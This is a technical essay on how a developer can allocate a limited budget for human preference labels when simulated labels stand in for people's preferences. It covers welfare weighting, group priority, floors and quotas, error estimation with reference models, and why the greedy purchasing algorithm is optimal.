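The formula is based on the worst-case spread of the total penalty, in which everyone outside the tail has a perfect utility of 1 and the rest of the penalty comes from the people in the tail.

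This makes the guarantee very loose. Suppose everyone has a utility of 0.90, the curvature is −5, the shift is 0.5 and the tail is the bottom 10 per cent. The average penalty is $1.4^{-5}$, or 0.186. If nine tenths of the people were perfectly represented, they would contribute 0.119 of that. The other tenth would contribute the remaining 0.067, which is a penalty of 0.674 each and corresponds to a utility of 0.58. The formula therefore guarantees a Tail of only 0.58, although the actual Tail is 0.90.

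Even an uninformed model, at 0.75, does better than the guaranteed figure in the example. The developer also already has a better guarantee. Collecting a label never lowers anyone's supervision utility, so Tail can't fall below its starting level, which was 0.77 to 0.78 in the four main collections of personas. Lowering the curvature to −20 would raise the guaranteed figure in the example to 0.76, which is still below that starting level.

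Ding and colleagues point out that a higher welfare score always raises the guaranteed minimum, but Tail can still fall. For example, one allocation might leave one of ten people at 0.80 and the other nine at 0.85, while another leaves one at 0.79 and nine at 0.95. With the same curvature and shift, the second allocation has the higher welfare score and the higher guarantee, but the lower Tail. The theorem gives a reason to expect a negative curvature to protect the worst-off somewhat, but experiments are needed to show how much.

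### Should the badly represented come first?

The best argument for a curvature below 1 is that the developer is responsible for choosing the simulator, while people don't choose to be hard to simulate. Replacing human labels with simulated ones saves the developer money partly at the expense of the people whom the simulator gets wrong, so it seems fair to spend more of the remaining budget on them.

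Another argument is that accuracy is worth more to people who have little of it. At 0.77, a person's simulated labels score barely better than always guessing 0.5, while someone at 0.95 has little left to gain. The argument is plausible but unproven. A rise from 0.77 to 0.79 might make no noticeable difference to the trained model's answers, in which case the developer would do more good by improving accuracy a lot for fewer people.

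A third approach is to ask what someone would choose without knowing which person in the pool they would be. Harsanyi thought that such a person would maximize average utility. Someone more cautious might prefer a guaranteed 0.762 to an even chance of being Ana at 0.85 or Ben at 0.70, which is also the preference implied by a curvature of −5. Harsanyi could answer that a proper measure of utility already includes this caution. Supervision utility doesn't include it, so his argument is compatible with a curvature below 1, but it doesn't determine which value the developer should pick.

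Hard-to-predict people could absorb the budget, but in this example giving extra weight to the worse-off person reduces the problem. When all gains count equally, Carla, who chooses at random, supplies all 40 of her labels before David supplies any. At $\rho=-5$ with a shift of 0.5, David supplies his first label after Carla's 31st. If the worst-off person always comes first, he supplies it after her 15th.

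This happens because a person's utility is 1 minus their average loss. The people with the lowest utilities therefore have, on average, the most error for each label to remove, so maximizing average utility already means collecting many labels from them. A lower curvature reduces their priority as those labels come in. In medicine, by contrast, a common worry is that treatment may hardly help the worst-off patient.

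The objection is stronger when a better-represented person has a few very large errors. Suppose Erin starts at 0.87. The model is badly wrong on eight of her 40 comparisons, with a loss of 0.60 on each, and nearly right on the rest. The developer can buy a total of 20 labels from Carla and Erin. A developer maximizing the average would buy labels for those eight comparisons and for 12 of Carla's, which have a loss of 0.25 each, removing a total loss of 7.8. Under strict priority for the worst-off, all 20 labels would come from Carla. They would remove a loss of only 5.0 and record 20 coin tosses, and the model would still be wrong about Erin's eight comparisons.

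A curvature of −5 avoids this because it leads to the same 20 purchases as maximizing the average, which is a good reason to prefer a moderate curvature to the max-min rule. Counting only avoidable error would also remove Carla's claim, but it could neglect people whose profiles reveal little.

Another problem is that people who are poorly represented in a set of labels may be well off. A wealthy person with unusual tastes may have a much lower supervision utility than a poorer person with common tastes, and the welfare function would then favour the wealthy person. A developer who is mainly concerned about people who are disadvantaged in other ways can express that more directly by giving that group a fixed weight.

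The people whom the simulator serves worst would also have to answer the most questions. In return, they would get more accurate training data but no guarantee of a better model. Paying them properly would partly address this problem.

Finally, the developer has to estimate everyone's utility before buying any labels. Errors in these estimates will make some people look worse represented than they are. When all gains count equally, a mistake about one person's overall utility doesn't change the weight of their labels. Under the max-min rule, the developer could spend a large part of the budget on one person whose utility was badly underestimated.

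## Giving fixed priority to a chosen group

Curvature favours whoever the labels currently represent badly. A developer who wants to favour particular people for some other reason can do it through the weights $w_i$. Ding and colleagues in effect count each member of the chosen group as $\gamma$ people and everyone else as one, then divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1:

$$w_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\gamma}{N+(\gamma-1)|G|} & \text{if person } i \text{ is in the group}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1}{N+(\gamma-1)|G|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

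Here $N$ is the number of people, $|G|$ is the number in the group, and $\gamma$, the group priority, is at least 1. In the African collection, 7 of the 77 personas are in the priority group. At $\gamma=2$ the weights sum to 84 before normalization, so each group member has a weight of 2/84 and each other persona has 1/84. The group's share of the total weight rises from 9 per cent to 17 per cent.

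Only the ratio between the weights affects which labels the developer buys. At $\gamma=2$ and $\rho=1$, the developer chooses a member's label over the best label from anyone else whenever it removes more than half as much error. The group's share of the weight therefore doesn't reliably predict its share of the budget. If the simulator already predicts the members well, doubling their weight may add few labels from them. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, however, doubling the weight of about a tenth of the personas gave that group more than a third of the budget.

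### A priority that does not fade

At $\gamma=2$ and $\rho=1$, a member's gains count double even if the member is already at 0.99. The developer will still buy fewer labels from the group over time, because it buys the most useful ones first.

With a lower curvature, the two kinds of priority multiply. Suppose a member and an outsider both start at a utility of 0.80, with a curvature of −5 and a shift of 0.5. The member's gains count double at first. This advantage shrinks as labels raise the member's utility, and disappears at 0.96. If the outsider is at 0.70 instead, it disappears when the member reaches 0.85. A developer can therefore favour a group up to a point without ignoring people who are much worse represented.

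### A requirement that the average misses

Maximizing the average can leave a group below a standard that the budget could have met. Ding and colleagues prove this with an example of two people who have one comparison each. The first person starts at 0.6 and the second at 0.3. The budget covers one label, which raises the person who supplies it to 1. The average is 0.80 if the second person supplies the label and 0.65 if the first does, so a developer maximizing the average asks the second person, and the first stays at 0.6. If the developer had promised to bring the first person to 1, it would have broken that promise even though the budget was enough to keep it.

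The label would add 0.4 for the first person or 0.7 for the second. The first person therefore gets it only if their weight is more than 1.75 times the second's, so a $\gamma$ of 2 is enough but 1.5 is not.

Here the average helps the worse-off person and group priority helps the better-off one, unlike in cases where the average neglects the badly off. Lowering the curvature makes the promise harder to keep. At $\rho=-5$ with a shift of 0.5, keeping it would require the first person's weight to be about six times the second's. Whether the example counts against the average depends on whether the developer had a good reason to make the promise.

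### Finding weights that meet a set of floors

Ding and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose the developer puts each person in exactly one group and sets a minimum average utility for each group. If the budget can meet all the minimums at once, then there are weights, equal within each group, for which at least one allocation that maximizes the weighted average utility meets the minimums. That allocation has the highest unweighted average utility of any that meets them.

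Their proof shows how to construct the weights. Suppose an educational assistant has two equally large groups of users, one that wants guided questions and one that wants brief answers, and each group has only four comparisons. The simulated labels have losses of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 in the guided group, and 0.30, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.18 in the brief group. The developer can buy three labels and wants an average of at least 0.95 for the guided group and 0.80 for the brief group.

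The developer first works out the fewest labels that would meet each floor, starting with the largest losses. The guided group needs two and the brief group needs one, which uses up the budget. (Any labels left over would go to the largest remaining losses in either group.)

The next step is to find weights that lead to the same purchases. In the guided group, the last label bought reduces loss by 0.15 and the next would have reduced it by 0.10, so the midpoint is 0.125. In the brief group, the corresponding reductions are 0.30 and 0.25, so the midpoint is 0.275. Making the weights inversely proportional to these midpoints gives the guided group 2.2 times the brief group's weight. Every label bought then reduces weighted loss by more than any label left out.

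The table shows what happens at other ratios.

| Guided group's weight relative to the brief group's | Labels bought (guided, brief) | Guided average | Brief average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 3 | 0.875 | 0.955 | 0.915 |
| 1.5 | 1, 2 | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.913 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 0.963 | 0.838 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 3, 0 | 0.988 | 0.763 | 0.875 |

Any ratio between about 1.67 and 3 meets both floors. The guided group misses its floor at lower ratios, and the brief group misses its floor at higher ones. Meeting both floors lowers the overall average from 0.915 to 0.900.

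The developer doesn't know the losses before people answer, so it can't calculate the right weights exactly. It can estimate the losses, try many values of $\gamma$ before paying for any labels, and keep the smallest value that appears to meet the floors. If the estimates are wrong, the real utilities may still fall below the floors.

Ties can also cause the developer to miss its floors. Suppose two people have two comparisons each, every loss is 0.4, and the developer has two labels and wants both people at 0.8. One label each would achieve this. With unequal weights, though, the person with the larger weight gets both labels. With equal weights, giving both labels to one person produces the same average as giving one to each, so the developer meets the floors only if it breaks the tie the right way. A curvature below 1 would solve this particular problem, because the second label for one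 person would then count for less than the first label for the other.

The theorem also lets every group have its own weight, whereas $\gamma$ raises the weight of only one. If two groups need different amounts of extra weight, there may be no single value of $\gamma$ that works. $\gamma$ also can't help if the people who fall short are outside the group, because it can't go below 1. The floors apply only to group averages, so a group can meet its floor even if some of its members are badly represented.

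In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) prove a similar link between floors and weights for trained models. They measure how much each person gains from a model's choices compared with random choices. They prove that maximizing the total gain while keeping every person above a floor is the same as maximizing a weighted total, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below it. The same result applies to groups.

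A test of this used the estimated preferences of 2,387 annotators over language model responses. Maximizing the total left some people worse off than random choices would have. Floors prevented this, but the average fell as the floors got tighter, and a small number of people accounted for the drop. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a linear function of known features of the responses, and it doesn't cover which labels to buy. Still, it's independent evidence that a developer who sets floors is also choosing unequal weights, whether or not the developer calculates them.

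### Floors, quotas and strict priority

A developer could use floors instead of weights. "The guided group should average at least 0.95" is much easier to explain than "the guided group has a weight of 2". But the developer then needs good estimates of the group's utility and of what the budget can achieve. If no allocation meets the floor, the rule has no solution, whereas a weighted sum always has a best allocation. And if the group's members choose almost at random, as Carla does, raising their average to the floor may take a large share of the budget.

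A quota reserves a set number of labels for the group. The developer only needs to know who belongs to the group, and outsiders can easily check that the developer met the quota. But a quota doesn't account for how well the labels represent the group. Five hundred labels could be far too many for a group the simulator already predicts well and far too few for one it predicts very badly.

The effect of a quota also depends on whether it includes the share the group would have had without it. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) considers reserving 20 or 40 per cent of vaccines for people in the most deprived neighbourhoods, on top of what they would get through the usual order of priority. If a group would supply 15 out of 100 labels without a quota, a quota of 20 that includes those 15 adds only five labels, whereas with a quota of 20 on top of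 them the group could supply as many as 35.

When there are several priority groups, the developer must also decide how to divide the budget among them. Aziz and Brandl (2021), in *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing*, point out that identifying priority groups is not enough, and they study systems that divide the supply into categories, each with its own ranking of patients. A developer could similarly reserve one part of the budget for guided learners, another for the people whom the simulator predicts worst, and the rest for the largest errors. Some people would qualify for more than one part, so the developer would also need a rule for which part should cover their labels.

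Strict priority means buying every label from the group before buying any from other people. At $\rho=1$, a very large $\gamma$ has almost the same effect. This rule needs no estimates either, but it can leave other people with nothing. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) quotes a 2010 document on rationing ventilators from Minnesota's health department, which rejected an approach under which health care workers might have received every ventilator in some communities, leaving none for anyone else, including children.

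The same could happen with labels. The seven members of the priority group in the African collection account for 4,284 comparisons, about 9.1 per cent of the pool. With a budget of 9 per cent, the other 70 personas would supply no labels. With a budget of 20 per cent, the seven would use 45 per cent of it, and many of their labels would replace simulated ones that were already accurate.

Weights seem the best choice when the developer's estimates are rough. With a moderate $\gamma$, the developer still collects an outsider's label when it removes much more error, and there is never a requirement that the budget can't meet. But the group can learn very little from $\gamma$ alone about what it will get, so the developer should also publish the estimated utilities.

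### Grounds for choosing a group

The formula works for any group, so a developer could use it to favour disabled users or the customers who pay most. Ding and colleagues leave the choice to whoever builds the application. Their main experiments use random groups, so the results can't help a developer decide which groups deserve priority.

The example of an educational assistant relies on the product's purpose. If the assistant is for guided practice, the people who want guidance are its intended users. The preferences in the example come from Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025). *SharedRep-RLHF* used grade-school maths problems and two invented groups. The majority's score for an answer was 80 per cent brevity, while the minority's was 80 per cent Socratic, step-by-step reasoning, and correctness made up the remaining 20 per cent for both. No real learners took part, so the experiment can't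 show who wants guidance or who learns more from it.

The learners who would benefit most from guided questions may be the ones who ask for quick answers, so a developer who gives priority to people with a stated preference for guidance could miss them. A developer who wants the assistant to guide everyone could instruct the model to do so. Group priority suits the narrower aim of learning what kind of guidance the group wants. The model in Ding and colleagues' set-up takes each user's profile as input, so more labels from learners who prefer guidance should mainly help it predict what kind they want.

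A developer might also favour a group because it's small. Mukherjee and colleagues studied MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains the model to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. In a test on film reviews, the minority group's average score was 0.673 when the group made up 20 per cent of the population, but 0.590 when it made up 1 per cent. A model trained with the true preferences scored 0.808. The method learns what a group wants from that group's data, so giving the group priority in training doesn't make up for having few labels from it.

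Besides buying more labels, another remedy is to also use the majority's data to learn the preferences that the two groups share. When Mukherjee and colleagues did this, the score at 1 per cent rose to 0.687. On the maths problems, this approach did better than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority was 10 per cent or less, but slightly worse at 15 and 20 per cent.

A group could also be given priority because its members are disadvantaged outside the dataset. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) bases its emphasis on marginalized groups on the capability approach, which judges a society by what each person is able to do and be. On this view, a group could deserve extra weight even if the simulator predicts its members well. The developer would still have to find these people. Kim, Balloli and colleagues describe identifying, reaching and engaging all the relevant groups as a continuing practical challenge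 for AI projects in *RelAItionship Building*. Discrimination law may also limit what the developer can do if it defines the group by race or sex.

### Who should decide

The people affected could help set the weights. Lee, Kusbit, Kahng and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations that serve people in need. They built a model of how each participant would allocate donations and had the models vote on where each donation should go. They also asked participants whether everyone's opinion should count equally.

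All but one participant said the weights should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to the recipient organizations, 19 per cent to volunteer drivers and 11 per cent to donors. They favoured the staff because the staff run the service and know most about it. Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the result, since even the donors ranked donors last or joint last. Each group's votes were split evenly among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100.

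This shows that ordinary participants can agree on unequal weights and give reasons for them. But only 15 people answered the question, almost all the participants were white, and the people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them because these clients generally knew nothing about how the service worked and the charity didn't have their contact details. A developer that consults its current users about $\gamma$ could similarly leave out the people with the most at stake.

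*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a similar procedure for public budgets. Participants help set the weights of different areas of impact, and each area then controls a matching share of the money. Every participant gets a receipt showing how their share of a virtual budget was spent. A labelling project could similarly tell each group how many labels it supplied and how much its estimated utility rose.

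Consulting people doesn't by itself give them any power over the decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) grades processes from level 0, where an organization decides alone, to higher levels, where the public's decisions bind it. In one of its examples, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and evaluate principles for a model. The paper rates this process level 1 because it only informed Anthropic's decision. The process could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would accept or reject the results, and level 3 if it had committed to adopting them. By the same standard, a developer that surveys users about $\gamma$ and then picks its own value is at level 1.

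Some people will object to any unequal weights because they think everyone should count the same. Labels aren't votes, and one person's label doesn't cancel anyone else's, which partly answers the objection. But every label bought from the group uses money that could have made someone else's data more accurate.

A better reply, drawing on Wojtowicz and colleagues' result, is that anyone who thinks nobody should fall below some minimum already accepts extra weight for the people who need it to stay above that minimum. But this justifies a minimum that is the same for everyone and could protect any of us. Giving a group fixed priority means choosing the beneficiaries in advance and favouring them however well they are doing, so the developer owes everyone else a reason for choosing that group.

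## Estimating the value of a label and choosing which to buy

A developer needs to know everyone's utility to compare allocations, but utility depends on answers that nobody has given yet. Ding and colleagues therefore estimate the error in every simulated label before buying any real ones. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), then buys labels in order of estimated welfare gain.

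### Estimating the error in a simulated label

The estimates come from reference models, which read the same persona, prompt and responses as the base model and make their own predictions. Their average prediction, $\hat\mu$, stands in for the true probability $p^*$ that the person prefers the first response. Putting it into the expected Brier loss gives each comparison a score:

$$s=\hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2=(\hat p-\hat\mu)^2+\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)$$

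The two terms estimate the base model's error and the person's unpredictability.

Suppose the simulated label is 0.8 and three reference models predict 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their average is 0.4, so the score is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. If the person has 40 comparisons, buying this label should raise their utility by about 0.01. Predictions of 0, 0.2 and 1 would give the same score, because the score uses only the average of the predictions. Some rival methods instead select comparisons on which the reference models disagree.

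The experiments used Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as reference models. For the persona collections, each model saw every pair of responses in both orders, and Ding and colleagues averaged the two predictions. This was a sensible precaution, because the order of options strongly affected GPT-4o in PRISM-X. If used as simulated labels, the reference averages would score about 85 per cent before any labels are bought, which is better than the base model's 81 to 82 per cent but still far from perfect.

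Even so, they help to pick useful labels. In the African collection, with a budget of 20 per cent and all gains counting equally, each label that WAPA chose reduced the loss by 0.43 on average. Random labels reduced it by 0.18 each, and a developer who knew every answer in advance could have reduced it by 0.74 per label.

The error in a score has a simple form:

$$s-\mathbb{E}(\hat p-Y)^2=(\hat\mu-p^*)(1-2\hat p)$$

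If the simulated label is 0.5, the right-hand side is zero, so the score is correct no matter how bad the reference models are. Their mistakes matter most when the base model is confident, which is also when a wrong simulated label is most harmful.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose Farid always prefers the second response, but the base model and all the reference models give the first a probability of 0.95. The true loss is 0.90, while the score is only 0.05. If the models make the same error on all his comparisons, the developer estimates his utility at 0.95 when it is really 0.10, and hardly any of his labels look worth buying.

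Lowering the curvature parameter $\rho$ makes this worse. At $\rho=-5$ with a shift of 0.5, a gain for Farid counts about half as much as the same gain for someone at 0.81, because he appears so well represented. At his real utility, it would count more than 100 times as much.

Reference models can also be wrong when the base model is right. If a person always prefers the first response, the base model might predict this with probability 0.95 while the reference models average 0.2. The score is then 0.72, although the true loss is almost zero. The developer wastes a label, but the answer at least reveals the reference models' mistake. If all the models share a mistake, the developer doesn't buy the label that would reveal it.

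Models could realistically share mistakes. All 23 that Occhipinti and colleagues tested came closest to college-educated annotators, so adding more models of the same kind might not help. The persona collections are also a fairly easy test because a language model produced their preferences, which may be easier for reference models to predict than a person's. On OpinionQA, where the answers came from real people, WAPA still raised average utility by 4.1 to 4.6 points more than random selection did, though an average can improve that much while a few people like Farid get nothing.

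A developer could guard against this by spending part of the budget on randomly chosen labels. In the African collection, a tenth of the budget would buy about 12 labels from each persona, and nearly all of Farid's would contradict the models' predictions. The average loss removed per label would fall from 0.43 to roughly 0.40, which seems worth accepting to find people whom every model gets wrong.

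### How the algorithm spends the budget

Once the developer has the scores, the procedure is as follows.

1. Sort each person's comparisons from the highest score to the lowest, and estimate the person's utility as 1 minus their average score.
2. For each person, calculate how much estimated welfare would rise if they supplied the label at the top of their list.
3. Select the label with the largest gain and cross it off that person's list.
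4. Raise that person's estimated utility by $s/M$ and calculate the gain from their next label. Leave everyone else's figures as they are.
5. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

If person $i$ currently has an estimated utility of $\hat U_i$, the gain from a label with score $s$ is

$$\Delta=w_i\left[h\left(\hat U_i+\varepsilon+\frac{s}{M}\right)-h\left(\hat U_i+\varepsilon\right)\right]$$

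The developer can complete the list of labels to buy before collecting any of them. Supervision utility assigns zero loss to a bought label whichever response the person picks, so the answers can't affect later choices as long as the predictions stay fixed. The list for a small budget is also the beginning of the list for a larger one, so a developer who finds more money can continue from where the first list ended.

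The running time is $O(NMT+NM\log M+BN)$, where $T$ is the number of reference models. The first term is for averaging their predictions and calculating the scores, the second is for sorting, and the third is for checking up to $N$ people at each of the $B$ purchases. The African collection has 77 personas, 612 comparisons each, three reference models and 9,424 labels to buy, so these terms come to roughly 140,000, 440,000 and 730,000 steps, which is very little computation.

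Collecting the predictions takes far more computation, which the formula leaves out. The three reference models made about 283,000 predictions for this collection alone, since each saw every pair twice. Across all the persona collections, they processed about 510 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The budget counts only human labels, so two methods with the same budget can differ a lot in how much computation they use.

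The developer can multiply $s/M$ by the person's current priority, $w_i(\hat U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$, instead of working out the exact gain. This approximation makes almost no difference when people have hundreds of comparisons, because each label moves a person's utility only slightly. When Ding and colleagues compared the two versions on their four main collections, the selections differed by at most one label per collection, out of more than 8,000.

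### A three-person example

With only two comparisons per person, each label matters much more. Suppose the developer can buy two labels, the shift is 0.5, and the scores are as follows.

| Person | Scores | Starting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0.40, 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Bella | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Chris | 0.38, 0.02 | 0.80 |

The next table shows the gains from each person's first and second labels. It leaves out the common factor that makes the weights add up to 1, since this doesn't affect how the gains rank.

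| Setting | Amir | Bella | Chris |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho=1$, equal weights | 0.200, 0 | 0.175, 0.175 | 0.190, 0.010 |
| $\rho=-5$, equal weights | 0.0275, 0 | 0.0505, 0.0226 | 0.0266, 0.0009 |
| $\rho=-5$, $\gamma=2$ for Chris | 0.0275, 0 | 0.0505, 0.0226 | 0.0533, 0.0018 |

The developer takes the two largest gains in each row, with these results.

| Setting | Labels bought, in order | Amir | Bella | Chris | Average |
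|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho=1$, equal weights | Amir, Chris | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.990 | 0.880 |
| $\rho=-5$, equal weights | Bella, Amir | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| $\rho=-5$, $\gamma=2$ for Chris | Chris, Bella | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.990 | 0.872 |

At $\rho=1$ Bella gets no labels, even though she is the worst represented. Her errors are spread evenly over two comparisons, while Amir and Chris each have one large error that a single label removes.

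At $\rho=-5$ she comes first. Her first label raises her estimated utility to 0.825, above the other two. Her second label has the same score as her first, but its gain is less than half as large, so the developer buys the next label from Amir.

Doubling Chris's weight puts Chris first and leaves Amir out, but their gains are so close that any $\gamma$ above about 1.03 would give Chris the label. A small error in the scores could also change which of them gets it. In a real pool, many comparisons near the cut-off will be this close, although choosing the wrong label then loses very little estimated welfare.

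### Why taking the largest gain each time is optimal

A greedy algorithm always takes the best next step, and it often misses the best overall choice. Suppose two labels from one person would add nothing separately but 0.30 together, while one label from each of two other people would add 0.10 each. With a budget of two labels, a greedy algorithm buys the two that add 0.10 each, for a total of 0.20, and misses the pair worth 0.30.

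Ding and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under their objective. When the number of labels from each person is fixed, replacing one of a person's selected comparisons with a higher-scoring one that was omitted raises that person's utility and leaves everyone else's unchanged. So there is always a best allocation in which each person labels their highest-scoring comparisons.

It remains to decide how many labels each person should supply. Let $x$ be the person's shifted utility just before a purchase and $d=s/M$ the amount that the label adds. The gain is the area under the slope of $h$ over that step:

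$$\Delta=w_i\int_0^{d}(x+z)^{\rho-1}\,dz$$

With each purchase, $d$ stays the same or shrinks because the scores are in descending order. $x$ stays the same or rises, and since $\rho$ is at most 1, the slope never gets steeper. So a person's successive gains never rise. The developer can't use a curvature above 1 because it could make a person's second label worth more than their first.

Buying from one person doesn't change anyone else's gains, so we can write out everyone's gains in advance, as in the table for Amir, Bella and Chris. Total welfare is the starting welfare plus the gains the developer collects. No choice of $B$ labels can add more than the sum of the $B$ largest entries in the table. The greedy procedure collects those entries, because the largest remaining entry is always somebody's next label. Ties don't matter, because equal gains add the same amount.

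### An old problem in dividing resources

Planners face the same problem whenever they divide identical units of a resource between uses with diminishing returns. In *Discrete Optimization Via Marginal Analysis*, Fox (1966) studied procedures for allocating a resource one step at a time under a single constraint. He showed that they produce undominated allocations, meaning no other allocation achieves more without using more of the resource.

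*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) restates the result for dividing a language model's reasoning budget and includes a simple test. An allocation is optimal if, for some threshold, every recipient's last unit was worth at least that much and every recipient's next unit would be worth no more. For Amir, Bella and Chris at $\rho=-5$ with equal weights, any threshold between 0.0266 and 0.0275 works. An auditor with access to the scores could use this test to check that the developer hadn't passed over a more valuable label.

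The same proof holds when each person is guaranteed a minimum number of labels. If a developer promises to collect at least five labels from each person and allocates the rest greedily, the result is the best allocation that keeps the promise.

The greedy procedure can also handle upper limits. *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* (2018) reviews later work, including a 1986 paper by Federgruen and Groenevelt, who showed that the procedure is still optimal under a broad family of constraints called polymatroids. For labels, this family includes a cap on each person combined with a cap on each country. The developer skips anyone who has reached their own cap or whose country has reached its cap.

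A developer can also run the procedure faster by keeping everyone's next gain in a priority queue. *A Survey of Algorithms for Separable Convex Optimization with Linear Ascending Constraints* (2016) gives the running time of the classical greedy algorithm as $O(B(\log n+F))$, where $n$ is the number of recipients and $F$ is the time needed to check that a further unit is allowed. In WAPA this check is trivial, because the developer only needs to know whether the person has any comparisons left. With a million users, each purchase would therefore take about 20 steps instead of a million.

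Ding and colleagues' proof therefore puts a familiar argument to a new use, which counts in its favour because mathematicians have checked the argument many times.

### Optimal for the estimates

The theorem guarantees that the chosen labels maximize estimated welfare. It doesn't require the reference models to be accurate, calibrated or independent of one another. This is a limitation, because the theorem would hold even if the models returned random numbers.

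If the estimate for every possible allocation is within some margin of its true welfare, the true welfare of the chosen allocation is within twice that margin of the best. At $\rho=1$, for example, if estimates of average utility are never off by more than 0.02, the chosen allocation is at most 0.04 below the best. The developer can't verify such a margin without buying labels. Even a small margin doesn't rule out a large error about one person. In a pool of 500 people, a mistake of 0.85 about Farid's utility shifts the average by only 0.0017.

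The proof also assumes that each label helps only one person, that all labels cost the same, that people report their true preferences, and that the predictions stay fixed. Real projects will often break these assumptions.

### Labels that help other people

Suppose Gita and Hana have identical tastes, and the base model makes the same mistake about both, with a loss of 0.40 each. A label from either one is enough to correct both. Igor has different tastes and a loss of 0.36. With two labels to buy and all gains counting equally, WAPA selects Gita and Hana, which removes a total loss of 0.80. Buying from Gita and Igor would remove 1.16.

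The theorem still holds for the objective as written, but that objective no longer describes what the developer wants. The developer could instead include the benefit to similar people in each gain, but the guarantee would then be weaker. If every label adds less as the developer buys others, as Hana's does after Gita's, the greedy choice achieves at least 63 per cent of the largest possible rise in welfare, by a standard result in optimization. If some labels are more useful together than apart, that guarantee fails too.

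Yüceer (1999) found that the greedy procedure still gives undominated allocations when parts of the objective interact, if the objective satisfies a version of convexity for whole numbers. Nobody seems to have shown that objectives for collecting preference labels meet this condition.

After buying labels, Ding and colleagues tried sharing information between personas by replacing each prompt's remaining simulated labels with averages over similar personas. They could also add a correction based on the base model's errors on the bought labels. A parameter between 0 and 1 set the strength of this correction, and they chose its value with a statistical test on the bought labels.

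The Brier loss on the remaining comparisons fell by 11 to 12 per cent. This improvement came from averaging the models' predictions over similar personas. None of it came from using the errors revealed by human answers to correct other predictions, because the correction selected by the test was zero in all eight cases (four collections with two welfare settings each). One possible reason is that WAPA buys labels where it expects the base model to be most wrong, and errors there poorly predict errors elsewhere. The zero corrections are weak evidence that spillovers between labels were small in these collections, since a different method of sharing might have found more.

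Training creates another kind of spillover because everyone's labels train the same model, so one person's answer can change the predictions for all the others. Supervision utility does not include this effect, which could be larger than the one the algorithm measures.

### Labels that cost different amounts

Labels cost more from some people than from others, for instance because they need a translator or because few people like them have signed up. A natural adjustment is to buy the label with the largest gain per euro. If each person's price per label is fixed, Fox's result still applies, and the allocation after each purchase is the best one for the money spent so far.

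Buying the label that adds the most per euro first may not be the best use of the whole budget. Suppose the developer has 10 euros. A label from Jonas costs 6 euros and adds 0.066, or 0.011 per euro. Lena could supply two labels for 5 euros each, and each would add 0.050, or 0.010 per euro. The developer buys from Jonas first and can't afford a label from Lena with the remaining 4 euros, although buying both of Lena's labels would have added 0.100.

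Choosing which labels to buy on a limited budget is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone must fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable contents. *When the Greedy Solution Solves a Class of Knapsack Problems* gives the exact conditions under which a greedy rule solves one family of these problems, and examines how large the error can be when it doesn't. For labels, the shortfall is never more than the gain from the first label the developer couldn't afford, which is negligible when there are thousands of labels to buy.

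The effect on fairness is more serious. Doubling the price of a person's labels halves their gain per euro, so it changes the order of purchases just as halving the person's weight would. If someone in the priority group has $\gamma=2$ but their labels cost twice as much as everyone else's, the priority disappears. The people who are expensive to reach may well be the ones models simulate worst, because the obstacles to recruiting them also keep them out of training data. A developer who doesn't want prices to decide whose preferences count could raise these people's weights to compensate, but would then buy fewer labels in total.

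### Careless and strategic answers

Careless answers are easy to correct for if the developer knows how often they occur. If a person records the wrong choice with probability $e$, a label reduces the loss by $s-e$ instead of $s$. For someone who misclicks 10 per cent of the time, the developer can subtract 0.10 from every score and stop buying that person's labels when the result reaches zero. Each further label from a person still gains no more than the one before, so the greedy procedure is optimal for the corrected objective.

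The proof also holds if people get tired, because fatigue makes later labels even less valuable. Fatigue could be severe, though. In the African collection at $\gamma=2$ and $\rho=1$, the seven personas in the priority group together supply over a third of all labels, more than 440 each. Personas don't get tired, but few people would read 440 pairs of chatbot responses with the same care from beginning to end. If people instead become more reliable with practice, the gain from each new label can rise, and the greedy choice may then be wrong.

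Some people may let a model answer for them. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse workers who can check an AI's suggestion or submit it unchecked. They prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to keep workers checking grows without limit as the AI improves. When the AI makes few errors, checking rarely changes the answer and so rarely increases the worker's pay.

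In one simple case, a worker who puts in effort $e$ between 0 and 1 catches a share $e$ of the AI's errors, at a personal cost of $e^2/2$. An employer who pays for each correct answer has to pay 5 units per correct answer to get workers to catch half the errors if the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and 50 units if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

Yin and colleagues recommend planting some tasks in which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong and paying a bonus to workers who catch the mistake. The incentive then depends on the size of the bonus and how many tasks the employer plants, not on how accurate the AI is. If one task in ten is planted, a bonus of 5 units gets the same effort as before and costs the employer an average of only 0.25 units per task.

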